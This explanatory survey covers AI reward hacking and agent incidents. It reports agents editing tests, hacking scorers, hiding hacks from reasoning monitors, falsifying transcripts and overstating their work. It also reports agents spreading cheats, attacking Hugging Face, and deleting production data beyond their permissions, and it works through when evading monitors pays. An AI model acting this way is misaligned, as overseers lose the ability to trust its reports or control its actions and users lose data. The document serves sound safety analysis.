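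*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists four ways in which a proxy and a goal diverge under optimisation. The mildest is measurement error. Suppose the true quality of some candidate programs averages 50 points, and a test adds random error as large as the real differences between them. If both follow a bell curve, programs that score 70 have an average true quality of about 60, and those that score 90 average about 70. The gap between score and true quality doubles from 10 points to 20, although the higher-scoring programs are still better on average.

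The other mechanisms can make the true result worse. A proxy may leave out something that hardly mattered until the optimisation began. It may also track the goal only up to a point. A call centre that rewards short calls may get quicker answers at first, but later its staff may hang up on difficult customers. Or someone may change the measurement without changing what it measures, for example by warming the thermometer instead of the room.

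In the best-known early case, an AI playing a boat-racing video game went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Rogero (2026) also gives a harmless recent case in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a scoring model to recognise a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher marks to text about such creatures. Later models learned from that text.

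### Fixing the bug or changing the test

Suppose a shop's billing program should add 20% tax to every order, but a bug makes it skip the tax on orders under £100. One of its ten tests checks that a £90 order comes to £108. The program returns £90, so the test fails. The shop asks an AI agent to make all ten tests pass.

The agent can correct the faulty line, or it can edit the test to expect £90. Either change raises the score from nine to ten. But if the agent edits the test, the shop still undercharges for every small order, and a passing test now hides the mistake.

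Developers train most current agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose that an honest attempt to fix the bug succeeds 60% of the time, that editing the test always works, and that the agent initially edits the test in 5% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 950 are honest and earn 570 rewards, while 50 are edits and earn 50. Edits are 5% of the attempts but 8% of the rewarded ones. If each round of training shifts the agent's behaviour to match the rewarded attempts, edits will make up more than half of all attempts after six rounds and about 90% after ten. Real training is more complicated, but it pushes in the same direction even if nobody wants the agent to cheat.

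The developers could add a monitor that looks for edited tests. Suppose passing earns 1 point, and the monitor takes this point away and subtracts another whenever it catches an edit. If it catches a share *d* of the edits, then:

average reward for editing the test = (1 − d) × 1 − d × 1 = 1 − 2d

An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, so editing earns more whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of edits. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses incentives of this kind and argues that when breaking a rule earns more even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what people want.

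### Why more capability can make it worse

A more capable agent gains less by cheating on the billing task. If it can fix the bug 99% of the time, editing the test has almost no advantage, and edits would still make up only about 5.5% of attempts after ten rounds. Capability reduces many other failures in the same way.

But organisations give more capable agents harder work. On a task where honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, edits would grow from 5% to 84% of attempts in two rounds. A more capable agent can also find more ways to raise its score and disguise them better. If the monitor catches 30% of edits on the billing task, cheating earns 0.4 and honesty 0.6. If the agent learns to hide its edits so that the monitor catches only 10%, cheating earns 0.8. Baum concludes that more training can therefore make an agent less safe.

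This may help explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third found the opposite. Another study in the survey found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Rogero is more confident that cheating methods have become more sophisticated.

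### What evaluators have found

Current language models can often recognise that they are missing the point, which the boat-racing program could not do because it had no general knowledge of races. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model on software and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. It wrote code that found the answer the scorer had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

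METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its larger set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. The model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench and may have got the idea from it, but the tasks may also have been harder.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR ran one task 20 times with each version of the instructions. The model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% with "please do not cheat" added, 95% with a request to use the methods the designer intended, and 70% with a statement that the work would support Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but no version came close to solving the problem. By contrast, METR knew of only one person who had cheated in this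 way, although it paid people more for better scores.

Newer models also cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted actions such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system outside the task as cheating, but cautioned that the term does not imply a human-like intention to deceive. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs.

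The largest differences between models appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and is run by the security company Gray Swan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios five times each. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

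These tests deliberately tempt the models, so they do not show how often users will meet the problem. Rogero also describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

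*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could pass by cheating. After it learned to cheat, they tested it in unrelated situations, where Rogero reports that rates of deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research rose drastically. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks.

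This would make reward hacking far more serious, because a developer who tolerated small cheats in training could end up with a model that can't be trusted elsewhere. But the effect may depend on the model and the training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

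Anthropic's researchers found a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so rewarding it does not also train it to disobey. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learns the cheats. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why it works and that later research has found gaps in it.

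Punishing a model for writing about cheating, the obvious remedy, can backfire. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training accidentally put pressure on this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

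Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model's written reasoning would then have omitted 11 of them at the start and 46 at the end, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would have recorded a drop in hacking even though hacking had increased. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The training pressure therefore probably caused the omissions, though the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

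### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share their work, a trick one agent finds can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Vaid fixed the experimental plans in advance and controlled what each agent saw of its teammates' work, so the results are good evidence about cause and effect.

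Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2% of the others did.

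Two details make the results less alarming. Vaid told some of the agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and 33% of them cheated before seeing anyone else do it. An agent could reasonably read that instruction as permission. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, far fewer than when the cheat had been accepted. Review may therefore offer some protection, though many agents still cheat.

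According to Import AI (2026), 100 agents at Google DeepMind were working together on 71 open mathematics problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the other 34. About 24% of the agents checked the false proofs, warned others or filed complaints, the technology site tbreak reports, but they had no means of stopping the rest.

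### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

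Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the benchmark contained unnoticed mistakes. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify such answers, so they tried to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal solutions.

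The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they expected the attack to help the group find a way to cheat and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

It is less clear how many of the agents started cheating because of the message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Vaid's experiment, by contrast, showed its agents a cheat. The foundation also knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the attack, whereas some of DeepMind's agents objected.

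Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI later reported that the agents had gone on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. Rogero adds that OpenAI had discovered agents misusing an internal system earlier that month. OpenAI withdrew their access, fixed the flaws and continued training. If the misuse had earned rewards, this training may have reinforced it.

According to The Decoder, METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers look for the causes of the worst ones. METR's own investigation could not explain how the behaviour arose in training, a question outside the agreed scope. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long records to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

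UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI simulated all the targets and switched off the safeguards that normally block such actions, so the results show what the model would attempt, but not what it could do to real systems with its safeguards on.

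### How to test for it

Held-out checks are tests the agent cannot see or change. The shop could run the billing program on 50 orders the agent never saw, and the missing tax would show up if some were under £100. But such checks catch only the faults they cover, and they must stay secret. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract a hidden set of tests during one METR evaluation. Published solutions cause a similar problem. When the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review Claude Opus 4.8's work on a popular benchmark, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known answer.

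Evaluators can also set tasks that cannot be solved honestly, so any pass involves cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20% when the instructions told it not to cheat. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. These tests measure something users care about, which is whether an agent admits that it can't do a task. However, they provide little evidence of how often an agent cheats when an honest solution exists.

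A third approach is to plant faults and see whether the agent finds them. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open every file, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. When agents left files unopened without saying so, they missed planted faults almost twice as often as when they opened every file. A user who read only the final report would not have known whether the agent had opened them all.

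Reviewers can also read the transcript, the record of an agent's actions and reasoning. METR examined runs with suspiciously high scores and had a second model look for cheating, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, both found the same two cases, the second model alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one. Both methods may have missed other cases.

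Transcripts can also mislead. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the Hugging Face incident contained entries that the agents had falsified, though only in small trials. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case in which marking software correctly accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and its explanation made the verdict look like a bug.

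An agent may also score low on cheating because it knows it is being tested. When peralice added a line to one tempting task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task.

The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but in about 30% of runs on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge how uncertain the rate is.

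### A fixable fault or early misalignment?

Some people see reward hacking as an engineering fault and think developers should close the hole in the scoring that the agent found. METR recommends fixing the scoring when a monitor finds an exploit, because punishing the model might only teach it to hide its cheating. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix this, since no customer wants a billing program with an altered test. The large differences between models suggest that training choices matter, and AISI thinks these choices strongly affect how much a model cheats. In 2025, METR described the cheating it had seen as mostly harmless and easy to notice.

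Others see it as an early form of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that conflict with those of the people it works for. They can point out that clear instructions did not stop o3, and that it recognised its plan went against the user's wishes. Closing one loophole may also not remove the tendency to look for others. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked some commands that agents used to find answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Baum argues that extra safety training may not be enough either, because an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

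The Hugging Face incident is hard to explain as a simple flaw in the scoring. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information, which is odd for a system that has learned only to raise its own score. But agents that were unlikely to pass had little to lose by volunteering, and others pressured them to do it. The agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators found no sign in the reasoning they examined of an intent to deceive people. That fits a narrow habit of cheating on tests better than hostility to humans, but the habit was enough to cause an attack on another company.

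Both sides can agree that imperfect rewards cause the problem, but they disagree about whether a model learns separate tricks or a general tendency to prioritize the score over the task's purpose. Anthropic's study supports the general tendency, while AISI's mixed replication suggests it does not always develop. The engineering view is more convincing for routine work with reliable checks, where the best models now seldom cheat and a developer can fix the faults that remain. It is less convincing for hard tasks that people cannot easily check, because a model that has stopped cheating and one that has learned to hide it can produce the same test results.

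## How do human mistakes and technical faults combine?

Many accidents happen only because a technical fault and a human mistake coincide. When no automatic test can tell a good answer from a bad one, organisations usually ask a person to check the output before anyone acts on it. This check is meant to be a second, independent chance to catch an error, but the reviewer has often seen the machine's answer first, may have little time, and may get into trouble for disagreeing with it. People who set up AI systems also make mistakes, such as giving an agent access it doesn't need.

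### Why a human check can fail

Automation bias probably helped a faulty cheating detector cause thousands of UK visa cancellations. The testing company ETS used voice recognition software to find stand-ins in its English exam, and the software flagged 97% of recordings. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. But the reviewers cleared none of the people the software had flagged. They declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classed the rest as questionable.

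A flag carries almost no information when almost every candidate gets one. Suppose 20% of candidates had used a stand-in and the software caught them all. Then 20 of every 97 flagged candidates, or 20.6%, would have cheated, barely more than the 20% among all candidates. Anyone who counted the flags could have seen that something was wrong, but a reviewer judges one recording at a time. Hoffmann also suspects anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The reviewers may also have lacked skill, since it is unclear whether they had any training in comparing voices.

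Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared its human supervisor is to take over. Supervisors who rarely have to act get little practice and stop paying attention, then have to take control when the situation is already too hard for the machine.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a Tesla driver who died in Florida in 2016. The driver had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On the last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry that was crossing the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) reports that US crash investigators listed overreliance on automation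 among the causes. But they also criticised the car's design, because tracking steering wheel use was not an effective way to keep the driver engaged.

Even an attentive driver may not have enough time to react when a driver-assistance system hands back control. Hoffmann reports that in many of the crashes the US road safety regulator investigated, this happened less than one second before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in a second.

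Other reviewers have the time and the knowledge, but are afraid to overrule the machine. NarxCare, a program for US doctors and pharmacists, gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse and overdose. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not determine them. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can search its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence therefore rely heavily on the score, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get the drugs they need.

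Hoffmann cites research in which explaining an AI system's output, an obvious remedy for these biases, sometimes made them worse. People who knew little about AI relied on it more, while people who knew more sometimes distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate.

### How many errors a reviewer leaves

A simple formula shows how much depends on the reviewer:

remaining error rate = model's error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)

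Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 0.5% of cases are still wrong. If the errors look plausible and the reviewer catches only 40% of them, 3% of cases are still wrong, six times as many.

A more accurate model can let more errors through if reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose developers cut a model's error rate from 5% to 2% by removing the obvious errors and leaving the plausible ones. If the reviewer's catch rate then falls from 90% to 40%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. This could happen in office work, where the mistakes of stronger models are harder to spot.

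Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 40% of the errors, together they reduce the 5% to 1.8%. If both anchor on the machine's answer and miss the same errors, 3% remain. The two ETS reviewers both received the same recording with the same flag.

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors and counting how many they find. If they find 20 of 50 plausible errors, the estimate is 40%, and the organisation should not assume that they catch 90%. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

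### Three deletions

An agent that can act may cause harm before anyone reviews its work. In three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted something important after people had made choices that allowed it to.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, was using a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted his company's production database, which held live data, without asking. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but nothing in the software enforced it. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

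Lemkin then asked the agent about recovering the data, and it replied that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had trusted the agent's answer, the company might have lost recoverable data. Replit responded by automatically separating development from production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

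**Kiro.** In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that shows customers what they spend on cloud services. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was disrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers also did not require a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

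Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also says that no customer enquired about the interruption. The newspaper's sources described an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS.

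Amazon's account explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it over a smaller repair. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment too, but we don't know whether an experienced engineer would have. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it considered the missing approval important.

The best-documented case is the April 2026 deletion of data belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts. According to the founder's account (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the part of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix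 it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

To do this, the agent searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its rules warned against destructive commands that the user had not asked for, but they couldn't block the deletion request. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the live database was gone within nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

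Railway's account gives the same sequence of events but some different causes (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or projects. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

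The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane could find no backup less than three months old, because Railway stored ordinary backups in the same volume as the data. Railway had other backups elsewhere and later restored everything. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

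At PocketOS, a narrower token would have blocked the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Engineers use several safeguards because it is unlikely that all of them will fail at once. If three safeguards fail independently, each 10% of the time, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. But if one shared cause, such as a token with too much access, disables all three in 2% of cases, they fail together at least 20 times as often. A single request at PocketOS removed the data and put the backups out of the customer's reach.

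### What users can see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for patterns in 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for known agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the linked news reports and dropped 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or a harm that did not arise between an agent and people.

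They also checked 280 of the records their searches had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of the total. However, all 23 fitted the categories they had already developed.

To build those categories, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. After more than 16 rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes, and an incident can involve several. They also recorded the agent's autonomy at the moment of failure as low if a person took part in each step, and high if the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or watched. To check their agreement, both researchers independently coded 139 incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

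The table shows how many incidents involved each failure mode, with the share of all incidents at that level of autonomy in brackets.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
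| Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Boundary violation | It does more than they asked, or reaches further | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
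| No timely intervention | Someone sees the failure too late to prevent its effects | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
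| Overextended authority | It uses old permissions for new purposes | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Boundary violations are equally common at both levels of autonomy. The biggest proportional difference is in the time available to intervene, which was too short in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts come from reports by journalists and others, so they don't measure how often each failure happens in use.

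Greater autonomy also changes what each failure looks like. Users with limited visibility of a simple assistant usually miss a single action, as when an Amazon Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. With a more autonomous agent, they may miss a series of actions. Someone asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop computer but could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

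Stopping an agent can also be harder than objecting to a chatbot's answer. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent built on OpenClaw start deleting emails in bulk. The director repeatedly sent commands from a phone to stop it, but it continued. By the time the director reached a computer and shut down the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

A company can at least try to correct a false statement. Microsoft removed a false accusation against a German journalist from Copilot's answers, although it returned after three days. An action may be harder to undo because it may destroy what a repair would need. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files, but it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a member who had never used the agent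 from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on the underlying model. A user asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been able to report what it found, the user would have received a list. But many products offer no option between letting the agent run and switching it off. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, the company disabled the whole tool.

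Incident records can't prove this conclusion, because they don't include pairs of cases that differ only in the set-up. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so they involve more capable models. The 12 categories came largely from low-autonomy incidents, so it is less surprising that all of them appear at both levels.

### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, keeping the model and the task the same and changing only the set-up. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient and discharge costs $500, but every missed case is fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

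No program could achieve both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27. The average cost is then at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14 patients, which misses at least half of the sepsis cases.

In the team, one agent acted as project manager and split the program into eight parts, one for each of the other agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 for the two weaker models. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.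 A company could not have used tests of a single agent to predict how a team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for less of the gap in the news task. The labels for these behaviours are also open to question, because the AI model that assigned them had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

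Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the code.

The agent at PocketOS did too much, while these agents did too little because they kept to their own parts of the program. Telling agents to take more initiative, or less, could therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. A safety lead has a clear reason to step in, while the other agents can stay within their tasks. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

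### How investigators trace the causes

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists its four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.

The 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona shows why the higher levels matter. Raji and Dobbe report that the car's software failed to identify the pedestrian and that the operator was looking at a phone, which was the unsafe act. A likely condition for that act was the monotony of watching a car that mostly drove itself. Supervision also failed, because Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did. At the organisational level, investigators blamed the company's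 "inadequate safety culture". Replacing the operator would not have fixed the supervision or the safety culture.

Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents. They look for causes in how developers built the system, the context it worked in, and how it handled the task. They divide task handling into observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. At PocketOS, the context included a token with too much access. The agent apparently also misunderstood which data the deletion would affect.

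The evidence for the misunderstanding is the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong. A language model can give a convincing account of its behaviour after the fact, and Ezell and colleagues note that even the reasoning it writes before acting does not always match what drives its actions. Investigators therefore need the full record of instructions, reasoning, tool requests and permissions. Public incident databases usually lack this information, and developers may delete it after about a month.

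Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous interactions before an accident happens. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the ways each part can fail, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. For example, Railway's programming interface correctly carried out a request with a valid token. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes four steps, which analysts could apply to PocketOS as follows.

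The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Here the loss is the rental firms' bookings, and the hazard is that one request can remove both the live data and the customer's backups. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint: no single request may remove both.

Next, the analyst maps who controls what and what feedback they get. PocketOS's staff instruct the agent, the agent sends requests to Railway, and Railway changes the stored data. The staff see the agent's messages but get no notice of a deletion until it has happened.

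The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can be unsafe. All but one, stopping too early, apply here.

| The action is | At PocketOS | A constraint that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Railway did not ask for confirmation | A person must approve deletions outside the agent's control |
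| Incorrect | The agent asked to delete live data | Agents doing test work cannot reach live data |
| Mistimed | Railway deleted the volume immediately | Deletions take effect after 48 hours |
| In the wrong order | The agent sent the request before checking what the volume contained | Railway shows what a deletion will remove before accepting it |
| Prolonged | A long-lived token stayed on the computer | Tokens expire soon after the work ends |

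Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The agent might delete live data because it confused two environments, someone gave it the wrong volume number, or an attacker planted instructions in a file. Better instructions might prevent the confusion, but a token without access to live data would protect against all three.

The analysis also shows that Railway's new 48-hour delay gives people time to notice a deletion, but an agent with a token for the whole account can still request one. Abdelwahab says Railway will make it clearer what each token gives access to, which will help only if customers then choose a token with narrow access.

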